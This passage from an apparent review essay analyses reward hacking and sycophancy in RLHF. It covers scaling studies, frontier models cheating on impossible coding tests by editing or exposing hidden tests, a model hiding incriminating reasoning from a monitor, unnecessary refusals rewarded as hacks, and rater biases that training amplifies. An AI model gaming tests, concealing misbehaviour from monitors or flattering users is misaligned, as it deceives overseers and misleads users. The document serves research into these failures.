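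### Two policy sizes against the same reward model

Gao and colleagues compared language-model policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, using the same 12-million-parameter reward model for both. The larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less from optimization. But both policies reached their peak gold reward at almost the same KL divergence and had almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. A second comparison, with a 3-billion-parameter reward model, gave similar results.

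Gao and colleagues found that the larger policy moved a shorter KL distance than the smaller one in the same number of reinforcement learning steps, although they had expected it to overoptimize sooner. They suggest that RLHF works like Bayesian inference, with the starting policy as the prior and the reward as evidence. On this view, a larger starting policy is a better prior because it imitates the human demonstrations more accurately, but it does not optimize harder against the reward model.

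Two policy sizes provide little evidence for any trend, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge, and these two differ only by a factor of five. A sudden change like those in the traffic simulations could still occur above 6 billion parameters. The similar peaks do show that a more capable policy doesn't necessarily exploit the reward model more. But this may be because the available exploits require little capability. For example, if the reward model overrates length, a 1.2-billion-parameter policy can already take advantage by writing answers that are too long.

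### From 2 to 32 billion parameters

In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL models, which accept images and text, with 2, 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters. Each prompt combined an image with a request, and the model was supposed to answer harmless requests and refuse risky ones. The team first trained each model on example answers to produce the starting policy, then applied reinforcement learning with one of three automated rewards.

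The outcome-only reward depends only on whether the request is risky and whether the response contains a refusal phrase such as "I cannot". Refusing a risky request scores +3 and answering it scores −3. Answering a harmless request scores +1.5 and refusing it scores −1.5. The answer-aware reward gives less weight to these scores and adds as many as 3 points for using the same words as a reference answer. The evidence-aware reward also adds points for naming objects from a list compiled for each image, and subtracts points for words found in neither the list nor the reference answer.

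A much larger model, with 235 billion parameters, judged the results in two ways. First, it labelled individual responses as hacking if, for example, they refused unnecessarily, ignored the image or were generic. The reward hacking rate is the share of responses with this label. Second, it scored each trained policy's response and the starting policy's response to the same prompt from 0 to 10. The reward-oracle gap is the average change in score from the starting policy to the trained one, so it is negative when training makes answers worse. The worse rate is the share of prompts on which the score fell.

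| Parameters | Hacking rate, outcome-only | Hacking rate, answer-aware | Hacking rate, evidence-aware | Worse rate, answer-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% | 25.5% | 27.7% | 40.0% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% | 35.3% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% | 41.7% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% | 14.1% | 26.4% |

Under all three rewards, larger policies hacked less often, and the scoring rules may explain why. About 36% of the training requests were risky. Leaving aside small adjustments for length and repetition, a policy that could not tell which requests were risky would average 0.12 points by refusing everything and −0.12 by answering everything. A policy that sorted them perfectly would average 2.04. Larger models can presumably tell harmless requests from risky ones more reliably, so they have less to gain from refusing by default.

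Yet the outcome-only reward made the 32-billion-parameter model worse. Its answers scored below the starting policy's in 54.9% of comparisons, and scores changed by an average of −0.64 points. At least a third of its answers must have become worse without counting as hacking, since the judge labeled only 18.3% as hacking. One likely reason is that the reward does not depend on what an answer contains. All three rewards subtract 0.01 points per word and add 0.1 for any response of more than five words. Under the outcome-only reward, a six-word reply to a harmless request therefore gets 1.54 points, while a careful 100-word reply gets 0.60. A larger model that recognizes the request as harmless still has an incentive to say almost nothing about it.

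The answer-aware reward removes much of that incentive, because a response that covers a quarter of the reference answer's words gains 1.5 points. With this reward, average quality rose at every model size, by 0.01 to 0.48 points. Even the 2-billion-parameter model improved by 0.21 points, while a model 16 times as large got worse under the outcome-only reward. Improving the reward therefore raised average quality when enlarging the policy did not. Even the largest model still gave a worse answer on 26.4% of prompts.

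Adding a keyword check for visual evidence to the answer-aware reward raised the hacking rate by 2.2 to 3.4 percentage points at every size. Yao and colleagues explain that a policy can collect the bonus by mentioning objects without using them to answer the question. In a separate test with questions about charts, they had a large model judge whether each answer was grounded in the image, and the hacking rate fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. They conclude that the check helps only if it is reliable. That is plausible, but the two tests differed in task as well as in the type of check.

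Yao and colleagues also ask whether training created the failures or left existing ones in place. Their newly rewarded failure rate is the hacking rate among responses that the training reward scores higher than the starting policy's response. This rate exceeded the overall hacking rate for both the smallest and largest models, under the outcome-only and answer-aware rewards, so gains in reward were concentrated on bad responses. They infer that training actively creates failures. The measure supports this only partly, because it does not check whether the starting policy's response was already a failure. If training shortened a needless refusal, the reward would rise and the refusal would count as a newly rewarded failure, even though the starting policy had also refused.

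The results have other limits. The main test set has 320 prompts, so the fall from 19.1% to 18.3% between 8 and 32 billion parameters is a difference of about three responses. The evidence-aware reward produced only 7 to 11 more hacked responses at each size, though the direction was the same all four times. The policies and the judge all come from one model family, and the judge's biases could affect every comparison. No human gave ratings during training, so Yao and colleagues avoid the term RLHF, although they expect the same mismatch wherever an imperfect proxy replaces human judgment.

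### Frontier models and software tests

Most evidence about policies as large as those leading developers deploy comes from evaluations of finished models. Much of it concerns programming, where the proxy is an automated test rather than a rater's approval. A model can exploit the test by, for instance, editing it or detecting when it is running. These programming evaluations can show whether more capable models look for exploits and use them, but they cannot measure the approval gap because no rater judges the work.

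In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests in two programming benchmarks so that they contradicted the written instructions. If the instructions imply that a function should return 4, the altered test might require 5. They told the model to follow the instructions and to stop if a test was wrong, so it could pass only by cheating. In the harder benchmark, which uses real software projects with many files, GPT-5 cheated on 76% of tasks in which one test had changed. In the benchmark of short, self-contained problems, it cheated on 2.9%.

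More capable models generally cheated more on the harder benchmark, but Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older and less capable Claude Sonnet 3.7. The benchmark makes honest success impossible, as in the last column of the invented figures above, so it does not measure how often these models would cheat on tasks they can solve.

Capability alone does not determine whether a model cheats after failing. On the short problems with contradictory tests, the strictest prompt, which told GPT-5 to stop and explain any flaw in the tests, reduced its cheating rate from 92% to 1%. On the harder benchmark, stricter wording reduced the rate only from 66% to 54%, but an option to hand the task to a human lowered it to 9%. The model's ability was the same throughout, so these differences reflect changes in its tendency to use an exploit.

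Cheating has also become frequent enough to interfere with measuring capability. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates frontier models, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated at a higher rate than any other public model it had tested with its standard software for running agents. In one case, the model exposed a task's hidden tests by hiding code in its intermediate submissions. METR estimates the task length, in human working time, at which a model succeeds 50% of the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate was about 11 hours when cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted as success.

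Excluding the cheating attempts gave an estimate of 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. The exclusion left no data for several of the long tasks, which suggests that cheating was most common on the tasks that were hardest to complete honestly. METR adds that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

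### From one generation to the next

Developers' own reports show that cheating and related behaviour have both increased and decreased as models improved. OpenAI reports in its system card for GPT-5.6, a document on the model's safety testing, that the model went beyond what users intended in programming tasks more often than GPT-5.5 did, though still rarely. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a large improvement in the next generation. Testers gave both generations extremely difficult hacking exercises and planted a second copy of the answer in the surrounding test system, where the model was not supposed to look. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted copy in 55.4% of attempts, and Astra did so in none.

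Astra solved only 1.3% of the exercises legitimately and still did not cheat, so better legitimate performance cannot explain this difference. OpenAI says it penalized cheating and unauthorized actions in other tasks during Astra's training, and built no training tasks to imitate this test. If so, the effect of the penalty carried over to a new situation. OpenAI also cautions that two planted targets in unusually hard exercises provide limited evidence about other work.

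Anthropic's models show a smaller change in the same direction. According to *Reward Hacking*, a third-party summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, that model cheated on 37.5% of impossible programming problems, compared with 45.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. With a prompt that discouraged cheating, the rates fell to 20.0% for Mythos Preview and 37.5% for Opus 4.6. On impossible tasks that involved using a computer's graphical interface, the same kind of prompt reduced Mythos Preview's rate from 13.3% to 3.8% but raised Opus 4.6's from 24.0% to 31.6%.

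Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model is less well aligned than the company's more capable recent Opus and Mythos models. This is a general assessment of behaviour, not a cheating rate, but it is also evidence against the idea that capability by itself makes models behave worse.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of size, because successive generations also differ in their training data, their rewards and the behaviour that developers penalize. OpenAI says it changed everything from the composition of Astra's pretraining data to the grading of its answers in reinforcement learning. A falling rate therefore shows that developers can reduce a known kind of cheating while capability grows, but not what would have happened if they had trained the larger model on the old reward.

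Lower rates of misbehaviour may also overstate the improvement if models recognize tests. In a simulation of more than 54,000 programming tasks from inside OpenAI, Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol (34 compared with 73). But Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When cases where either model showed such awareness were excluded, the reduction was about 57%, so awareness that appears in the reasoning does not explain the reduction.

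However, a monitor assigned these flags by reading the models' reasoning, and OpenAI also found that Astra is less likely to include incriminating information there. METR had warned in its note on GPT-5.6 Sol that a sharp fall in visible misbehaviour could justify more concern, because a later model might have learned to avoid detection.

### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from whether the reward stayed fixed as the policy grew. Pan et al. and Gao et al. held each proxy constant. Yao et al. scaled the policy under each fixed reward but also changed the reward, and got the best results from combining the two. Between generations of commercial models, the reward almost certainly changed. Developers can penalize an exploit before training the next model, but only if someone notices it. This resembles Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's condition that a person keeps updating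 the proxy.

The studies also differed in how much they optimized their policies. Gao and colleagues compared their two policies at equal KL divergence. Yao and colleagues trained every model size for five passes over 649 prompts with a KL penalty, so their largest model may not have come close to the highest reward it could reach. Under the outcome-only reward, the smallest model's answers kept getting worse as training continued. Longer training could change how the sizes compare, especially if larger models take longer to lose the good behavior they start with.

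A policy can use only the exploits it can find and carry out. Stopping a car on a ramp required a network above a certain size, and extracting hidden tests requires considerable programming skill, so greater capability creates new ways to exploit the reward. Refusing everything takes so little skill that even the smallest model in Yao and colleagues' experiment could do it, so extra capability there mainly improved the honest alternative.

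That advantage shrinks when exploiting the reward scores higher than doing the task well. Yao and colleagues tested an extreme case, a reward that gave 5 points for one exact refusal sentence, whatever the request, and far less for anything else. With GRPO, the algorithm in their main experiment, the hacking rate stayed between 48% and 53% for models from 2 to 8 billion parameters. With RLOO, it stayed at 67% to 68%, and the average loss of quality grew with model size. Size clearly helped only with a third algorithm, DAPO, where the hacking rate fell from 67.2% to 45.5%.

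Whether a larger policy helps in RLHF depends partly on which answers raters reward. A policy that knows more can get more reward by being right if raters usually prefer correct answers to plausible wrong ones, but the extra knowledge does not help if they prefer answers that confirm their own opinions, as in sycophancy.

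## What better-calibrated raters can and cannot correct

Developers who want ratings to favour correct answers can try to find or train better raters, who may be better in several ways. They may make fewer random mistakes or agree with one another more often. Their stated confidence may match how often they are right. They may share fewer biases, or see more of the relevant evidence, for example by opening the spreadsheet that an answer is about. Raters may improve in all these ways at once, but they can also improve in one without improving in any of the others.

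Suppose an expert knows which of two answers is better in each of many comparisons. On every comparison, each member of one panel has a 70% chance of picking the better answer, and the members' errors are independent. Members of another panel always pick the longer answer, which is better in 60% of the comparisons.

| Panel | Two raters agree | One rater is right | A majority of 25 is right |
|---|---|---|---|
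| Independent errors | 58% | 70% | 98% |
| Always the longer answer | 100% | 60% | 60% |

The panel that judges by length has no noise and agrees perfectly, yet it is wrong in 40% of comparisons. Adding more members who judge the same way would not change any verdict. The members could still be well calibrated in the forecasters' sense. If each reported 60% confidence in every choice, their confidence would match their accuracy.

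Reporting that confidence would help a little by weakening the reward for the bias, but the reward would still favor the longer answer. Standard RLHF records only the choices, and this panel chooses the longer answer every time, so training would push the difference in reward as high as it could. Training on the stated 60% instead would give a difference of log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. With a KL penalty of weight 0.1, the best policy would still multiply the odds of the longer answer by about 58.

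### Fewer random errors

Suppose careless raters reverse one label in four, whatever the answers contain. An answer that would otherwise win 80% of its comparisons now wins 65%. It is still preferred, but its margin above 50% has halved, so measuring the preference equally well takes about four times as many labels. If every comparison is relevant to every prompt, Aouad and colleagues' formula implies that this noise is a modest problem that buying more labels can solve, since quadrupling a dataset of 10,000 comparisons raises the ceiling on improvement by only about 7%.

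An experiment with real and simulated raters suggests that noise can do more harm than that. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) built a simulator in which language models stand in for human raters. They started from a 7-billion-parameter policy and collected comparisons from three sources on 10,000 instructions. The sources were crowdworkers, a pool of 13 simulated raters made from several models and prompts, with a quarter of the pool's labels reversed at random, and GPT-4 with a single prompt.

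The team measured each source's variability by how often a fresh label differed from the majority of three others. The rate was 0.35 for the crowdworkers, 0.43 for the noisy pool and 0.10 for GPT-4. Random labeling would give 0.5. The team then trained reward models on the labels and optimized policies against those models. With labels from the crowdworkers or the noisy pool, the policies' win rate against a reference model rose and later fell as the reward model's score increased. With GPT-4's labels, the win rate did not fall in the range they tested. Overoptimization was strongest when the simulation combined reversed labels with 13 different raters, but it also seemed to occur with reversed labels alone.

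GPT-4 also judged the policies trained on its own labels, so that comparison could not reveal any bias in GPT-4's judgments. In a further test, which avoided this problem, people judged policies trained with PPO on labels from each source.

| Source of training labels | Win rate according to human raters |
|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 55% |
| GPT-4, single prompt | 50% |
| None (starting policy) | 44% |
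| Noisy simulated pool | 43% |

GPT-4's labels beat the noisy pool's by seven points. Some of that difference may arise because GPT-4 is a better judge than other members of the pool, but the result still makes noise look more harmful than the 7% calculation suggests. Aouad and colleagues' ceiling assumes the best possible use of the data, and noise may push real reward models further below it.

The crowdworkers' labels produced the best policy, even though they varied more than three times as much as GPT-4's. The crowdworkers had an advantage because human raters also judged the final policies. If a developer wants human approval, noisy human labels can be a better training target than more consistent labels from a model whose preferences are only similar to people's.

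Overoptimization also occurs without label noise. Gao and colleagues used noise-free gold labels, and the gold reward still rose and then fell. This is compatible with the AlpacaFarm result, because the AlpacaFarm policies trained with clean labels may have stopped short of the peak. AlpacaFarm's reward models had 7 billion parameters, more than twice as many as the largest proxy in Gao and colleagues' experiment, where larger proxies reached their peak later. Coste and colleagues' results also suggest that noise makes overoptimization worse, since their ensembles improved on a single reward model by more when a quarter of the labels were reversed.

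### What agreement rates leave out

People who compare language model outputs often disagree. In AlpacaFarm, a crowdworker agreed with the majority of three others 66% of the time, even though the researchers had kept only the 16 of 34 applicants who agreed with them on more than 70% of test questions. AlpacaFarm's pool of simulated raters, before any labels were reversed, matched the human majority 65% of the time, and the best single GPT-4 prompt matched it 68% of the time. Agreement was higher in Stiennon and colleagues' summarization project, at 77% between raters and researchers and 73% among researchers.

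These rates are not directly comparable, because a majority is easier to agree with than an individual. If all raters were equally accurate and made independent errors, 66% agreement with a majority of three would correspond to about 62% agreement between two individuals, compared with 50% if they chose at random.

Very different raters can also have the same agreement rate. Two people will agree 73% of the time if each is independently right in 84% of comparisons, or if they always make the same choice in 46% of comparisons and toss coins in the rest. In the second case, the rate would be the same even if all their choices in that 46% were wrong.

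Screening raters for agreement removes careless ones but keeps any bias that raters share with the people screening them. In AlpacaFarm, both the crowdworkers and the simulated raters preferred longer answers, and best-of-16 sampling increased the average answer length from 278 to 570 characters. A simulator that agrees with people because it also prefers longer answers will pass an agreement check and still train a policy to write longer ones.

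Working conditions could also produce a shared bias. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that raters under sustained stress may come to favour answers that offer immediate and unconditional emotional validation. Suppose a fifth of all labels come from raters under such stress, and that the stress makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the validating answer. A validating answer that would otherwise win half its comparisons would then win 53%. Expected agreement between two raters would rise only from 50% to 50.2%, so a quality check based on agreement would not reveal the bias.

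The resulting difference in reward is only 0.12, but training with a penalty weight of 0.1 multiplies the odds of the validating answer by exp(0.12/0.1), or about 3.3. More raters under the same conditions would not remove this shift.

Shared conditions also make the shift harder to detect. If raters work in groups of n and their labels have a correlation of ρ within each group, dividing the number of raters by 1 + (n − 1)ρ gives the equivalent number of independent raters. With groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 raters are equivalent to about 48 independent ones. The standard error on a 50% win rate then rises from 1.6 percentage points to 7.2, which is large enough to hide a three-point shift.

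Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present this as a hypothesis, and all the numbers above are illustrative. Most of the evidence for psychological strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, and nobody has measured the correlation among RLHF raters. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest looking for preferences that drift during a session, vary with the topic or change at the same time across raters. If labels stay stable after controlling for topic, model version and instructions, the hypothesis becomes less likely.

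### Two worlds with the same labels

Drift in raters' judgments can reveal that they are inconsistent, but a steady bias does not, so it may be impossible to tell from the labels alone whether the raters are right.

*Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025) describes two possible worlds that differ only on a set of hard prompts. On those prompts, raters lean towards the better answer in one world and the worse answer in the other. Suppose the hard prompts are questions about spreadsheet errors, each with a confident answer and a cautious one.

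| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Better answer | Confident | Cautious |
| Chance that a rater picks the better answer | 60% | 40% |
| Chance that a rater picks the confident answer | 60% | 60% |

A developer can observe only the last row, which is identical in both worlds. Gaikwad assumes that labels on all other prompts are split evenly in both worlds, so they can't distinguish the worlds either. A million labels would give a very precise estimate of the 60% but would not make either world more likely than before. A larger reward model would only reproduce the 60% more accurately. Reducing noise would not help if it only raised the figure from 60% to 90% in both worlds.

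Let γ be the value at stake on the hard prompts, averaged over all prompts, and suppose it is the same in both worlds. A policy that gives the confident answer to a share q of the hard prompts loses (1 − q)γ in World 1 and qγ in World 2. The larger of these losses is at least γ/2, regardless of the number of labels or the size of the model.

Gaikwad's own theorem gives a much weaker result. It puts the loss in the worse of the two worlds at no less than

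(γ/4) exp(−nακ), with κ = 4ε·atanh(2ε),

where n is the number of comparisons, α is the share of prompts that are hard and ε is the size of the lean, 0.1 in the table. If 5% of prompts are hard, this minimum falls to 0.4% of γ after 1,000 comparisons and practically disappears after 10,000. That hardly fits the paper's subtitle, "Why the Gap Always Wins".

The discrepancy comes from κ, which is meant to measure how much each label on a hard prompt helps to tell the worlds apart. The proof calculates κ as the KL divergence between a 60% and a 40% chance that a rater picks the better answer, but the developer cannot see whether the rater did so. The developer sees only which answer the rater picked, and the chance of that pick is 60% in both worlds, so the divergence is zero. The theorem is still true because γ/2 is larger than the minimum it gives, but the channel Gaikwad defines implies a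 permanent loss instead of a temporary one.

Knowledge from outside the labels can still make one world more probable than the other. A model might have learned in pretraining that hidden rows often cause wrong totals, and so assign World 2 a higher probability. By Bayes' rule, the labels would not change that probability. But ordinary reward-model training fits the labels, so it would favour the confident answer in either world.

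The two worlds are also a worst case, because they have to mirror each other exactly. Real raters who are fooled may behave differently from raters who are right, for example by taking longer or by changing their minds when they see the same pair again. Developers could use such differences, but they would first need cases with known answers to learn which behaviour goes with which kind of error.

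### Knowing which prompts are hard

Gaikwad argues that the problem becomes solvable if developers have a "calibration oracle", a flag that marks the hard prompts. They would collect labels only on flagged prompts and use the majority label to infer which world they are in. With the same 5% of hard prompts and a lean of 0.1, reducing the loss to 1% of γ would take about 230 labels. Finding that many hard prompts would require drawing about 4,600 prompts in total.

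This procedure relies on the same mistaken assumption that labels differ between the worlds. In the table, the majority favours the confident answer in both worlds, so the test always selects World 1. If that is wrong, the policy loses all of γ, and more labels only make the developer more confident in the error. The developer therefore needs to know which way the raters lean, in addition to flagging the hard prompts.

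The flag still helps in choosing which comparisons an expert should review. Without it, an expert who reviewed 1,000 random comparisons would see about 50 hard ones, whereas with it all 1,000 would be hard. Within Gaikwad's model, a single reliable verdict on a hard prompt would show the direction of the raters' bias, because that direction is the same on all hard prompts. In practice it probably varies by topic, so each topic would need its own verdicts. Gaikwad suggests using separately adjudicated comparisons to estimate the size of the bias. These would also show its direction, which matters more here.

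### How much a label can carry

Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, argues that labels face a limit even without a misleading bias. A rater first condenses what they want into a judgment and then expresses that judgment as a label, and each step can lose information. Let C be the most information, in nats, that a label can carry about what the rater wants. If there are M equally likely things the rater might want, and serving the wrong one costs 1, then

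average loss ≥ 1 − (C + log 2)/log M.

With 1,024 possibilities and a yes-or-no label, C is at most log 2, so the average loss is at least 0.8. The formula does not include the size of the dataset. Cao concludes that more labels alone cannot reduce the loss below 0.8, and that developers need raters who can convey more.

The bound assumes, however, that the learner receives only one label about each target before it acts. Ten well-chosen yes-or-no questions, answered without error, are enough to identify one possibility out of 1,024. If m labels concern the same target and their errors are independent, they can carry up to m times as much information, so mC replaces C. The lower limit on the loss then reaches zero with nine error-free labels. If raters answer correctly only 75% of the time, each label carries at most 0.19 bits, and the limit reaches zero with 48 labels. Once the limit is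 zero, the formula no longer rules out a perfect result, but achieving one would take more labels.

In analyzing training, Cao similarly assumes that every example in the dataset has a new, independent target. Real raters' standards carry over from one prompt to the next. Someone who dislikes invented sources in a history answer will also dislike them in a medical one, so labels on many prompts can provide evidence about the same preference.

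The limit still holds if the labels share their errors. If every rater misunderstands a question in the same way, further labels repeat the same judgment and add no information beyond it. The two worlds are an extreme example, because no number of labels provides any information about which world is real. Whether more labels help therefore depends less on how much information each label can carry than on whether it adds information that earlier labels lack.

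### Modelling the raters' mistakes

If developers knew how raters go wrong, they could correct for the errors. The Bradley-Terry formula is a simple theory of error, in which raters make fewer mistakes as the difference in quality between two answers grows. Researchers have tried to replace such theories with more realistic ones, for example by allowing for short-sightedness or false beliefs.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show why behaviour alone cannot determine what a person wants. They treat behaviour as the result of a reward, which represents what the person wants, and a "planner", which turns the reward into actions and contains all the person's irrationality. For any behaviour and any reward, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward. A rater who always chooses the confident answer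 may therefore want confident answers and choose well, want cautious answers and choose badly, or want nothing and choose by habit.

Armstrong and Mindermann find that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do, does not help resolve this ambiguity. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. Reversing both the reward and the planner, as in World 2, gives the same behaviour and adds almost nothing to the program. Some absurd explanations, such as that people want exactly what they do at every moment, are simpler than a realistic account of human bias. The result assumes a reasonable programming language, since in a contrived one any explanation could be the shortest.

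They conclude that developers have to add "normative assumptions", meaning assumptions about what people want or how they err that observation cannot supply. People constantly judge one another to be irrational and often agree about it, so they must already share many such assumptions. A developer can still assume that raters want correct answers, but the proof means that the developer cannot infer this from the raters' choices.

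A reasonable theory of error may not need to be perfect. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) studied how mistakes in a model of human behaviour affect the reward that a learner infers from demonstrations of a task. Their first result is discouraging, because it shows that for any dataset with continuous actions, there is a possible human whose behaviour differs from the model by an arbitrarily small KL divergence but whose inferred reward is badly wrong. However, constructing this human requires changing the probabilities of exactly the actions in the dataset, which they consider unlikely in practice.

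Their main result excludes such cases by assuming that the log-probability of each action is a strongly concave function of the reward parameters. Roughly, as a parameter increases, an action that has started to become less likely cannot become more likely again. Then

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × KL divergence,

where the divergence is between people's actual behaviour and the model's prediction of it at the true reward, and c measures how strong the concavity is. A better model of human error therefore guarantees a tighter limit on the error in the reward. In grid-based simulations and a moon-landing game, with simulated biases and with real players, Hong and colleagues found that small errors in the human model did not cause large errors in the reward.

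A small error in the reward can still reverse a ranking. If the cautious answer in World 2 is truly better by 0.41, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that 60% of raters will choose it. In fact 60% choose the confident answer, so the inferred difference is 0.41 in the wrong direction. The divergence between the predicted and actual choices is only 0.08 nats, and the squared error is 0.66, just within the theorem's bound of 0.68 (c is 0.24 here). If the cautious answer were better by 5, the divergence would be 2.3 nats and the bound would be far looser.

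Developers also cannot calculate this divergence from ordinary labels, because that requires the true reward. They need some comparisons whose right answer they know, or some raters who can find it.

If one rater in ten can open the spreadsheet and always picks the correct answer, while the others still pick the confident one 60% of the time, the confident answer wins 64% of comparisons in World 1 and 54% in World 2. A learner given the share of raters who can check could use this difference to tell the worlds apart. An ordinary reward model would still score the confident answer higher in both worlds until more than one rater in six could check. Developers who record which raters opened the spreadsheet need far fewer raters who can check, because those raters always pick the confident answer in World 1 and never in World 2.

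## When raters approve of the wrong answer

Real raters make choices similar to that of the hypothetical rater who prefers a confident wrong answer about a spreadsheet. Researchers have studied these choices mostly through sycophancy, a model's tendency to endorse a user's false belief, such as the belief that Sydney is the capital of Australia.

### What raters reward

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested whether crowdworkers preferred responses that agreed with the user. They used Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two responses. GPT-4 compared 15,000 pairs of responses on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or better matched the user's beliefs. The team then fitted a statistical model to predict the crowdworkers' choices from these features. On new pairs, it was right 71.3%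 of the time, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently one of the strongest predictors that raters would choose a response. Truthful responses were also more likely to be chosen. With other features held equal, no single feature changed a response's chances by more than about six percentage points.

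Sharma and colleagues also had people choose between a correction and flattery. They collected 266 common misconceptions and had a model write two answers to each, a convincing one that agreed with it and a helpful one that explained the error. Five crowdworkers judged each pair. They mostly preferred the correction, but less reliably for the harder misconceptions. They had to judge two well-written arguments without internet access. They had not stated the misconceptions themselves, so the pleasure of being agreed with cannot explain their mistakes.

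The reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 made similar mistakes, preferring the sycophantic answer to a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. It usually preferred a correction that explained the error, but on the hardest misconceptions it still preferred the sycophantic answer 45% of the time. Researchers also drew 4,096 responses from a deliberately sycophantic model and used different rewards to select the best. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the responses selected using Claude 2's reward model were sycophantic, compared with about 25% of those selected using an ideal reward that always prefers the truth.

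Many users are right, so agreeing with them is not always a fault. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) therefore separated valid from invalid claims in three datasets of human comparisons. Besides HH-RLHF, it used Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on responses from competing models, and Community Alignment, which samples annotators from five countries. An automated grader scored how far each response agreed with the user. The table shows, in percentage points, the share of comparisons in which raters preferred the more agreeable response minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

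| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple explanation that models learn to flatter because annotators generally prefer agreement. In HH-RLHF, raters rewarded agreement more when the user made a valid factual claim than when the user made an invalid moral claim. But a reward model trained on many valid claims could still learn that agreement is good in general and apply this to invalid ones, which would be a reward-model gap. In Chatbot Arena, voters themselves preferred the more agreeable response to invalid moral claims, which points to an approval gap.

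### How optimization amplifies a small preference

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what training does with such a preference. They consider prompts that state a false belief and label each response A = 1 if it agrees and A = 0 if it corrects the user. Optimization pressure is β, which equals 1/λ, where λ is the weight of the KL penalty. For the best policy at that pressure,

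change in the share of agreeing responses = Cov(A, exp(βr)) / E[exp(βr)],

where r is the reward and both the covariance and the average E are over the starting policy's responses. Agreement therefore increases exactly when agreeing responses tend to have larger values of exp(βr) than corrections do. Write p for the starting share of agreeing responses, and m₁ and m₀ for the average of exp(βr) among agreeing responses and corrections. The change is then

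p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / [p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀].

Suppose 30% of the starting policy's responses agree with the error, and each scores 0.5 higher than every correction. Training at pressure β multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(0.5β), which raises the share of agreeing responses from 30% to 54% at β = 2 and to 76% at β = 4. Best-of-n sampling depends only on the ranking, so a much smaller advantage would have the same effect there. Picking the best of four responses returns a correction only if all four are corrections, so the chance of returning an agreeing response is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%.

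Optimization could therefore amplify the six-point effect in HH-RLHF. If agreement raises a response's chance of winning from 50% to 56%, the Bradley-Terry formula gives a reward difference of 0.24. With a penalty weight of 0.1, or a pressure of 10, the share of agreeing responses would rise from 30% to 83%.

Under weak pressure, agreement rises if agreeing responses have a higher mean reward than corrections, by roughly β·p(1 − p) times the difference. Under strong pressure, the highest scores matter more than the averages. Suppose every agreeing response scores 1, while one correction in ten scores 3 and the rest score 0. Agreement rises at first because agreeing responses have the higher mean, but above a pressure of about 0.93, the few high-scoring corrections bring it below its starting level. A few very persuasive sycophantic responses could have the opposite effect.

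The mean difference in reward comes from the raters' preferences. Shapira and colleagues average the log odds that raters prefer an agreeing response to a correction, across all pairs that contain one of each. If the raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry formula, the learned reward favours agreement on average exactly when these mean log odds are positive. The difference of 0.5 in the example corresponds to 62% of raters choosing agreement.

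The direction of the bias depends on the size of the wins and losses as well as their number. Suppose agreement wins 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten but only 1% of the time in the tenth. Raters then choose agreement 54% of the time overall, yet the average log odds are slightly negative because the large losses outweigh the narrow wins.

Raters might favour agreement because it seems kinder or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but do not test, that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the responses. Chatbot Arena voters judge answers to their own prompts, so the large figure for that dataset fits the conjecture, but the three datasets differ in many other ways.

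Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement. For each prompt, they instructed a language model to write 64 agreeing responses and 64 corrections, then scored them with three public reward models of about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. The larger reward models favoured agreement about as often as the smallest. One would expect this if the preference came from the raters, although the three models also differ in architecture and training data.

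The measured preference also predicted the effect of optimization. As n grew, best-of-n made a separate policy more sycophantic on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and less sycophantic on the others. The same policy was more sycophantic after PPO training than before it.

The 30% to 40% figure has two weaknesses. First, the opposite instructions may have changed the tone of the responses as well as their content, as Shapira and colleagues acknowledge, and reward models may give higher scores to an encouraging tone. Second, in one of their prompt templates the user suggests the correct answer, so agreeing is not a fault. If the figure includes those prompts, the true rate is probably lower.

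### Penalizing agreement

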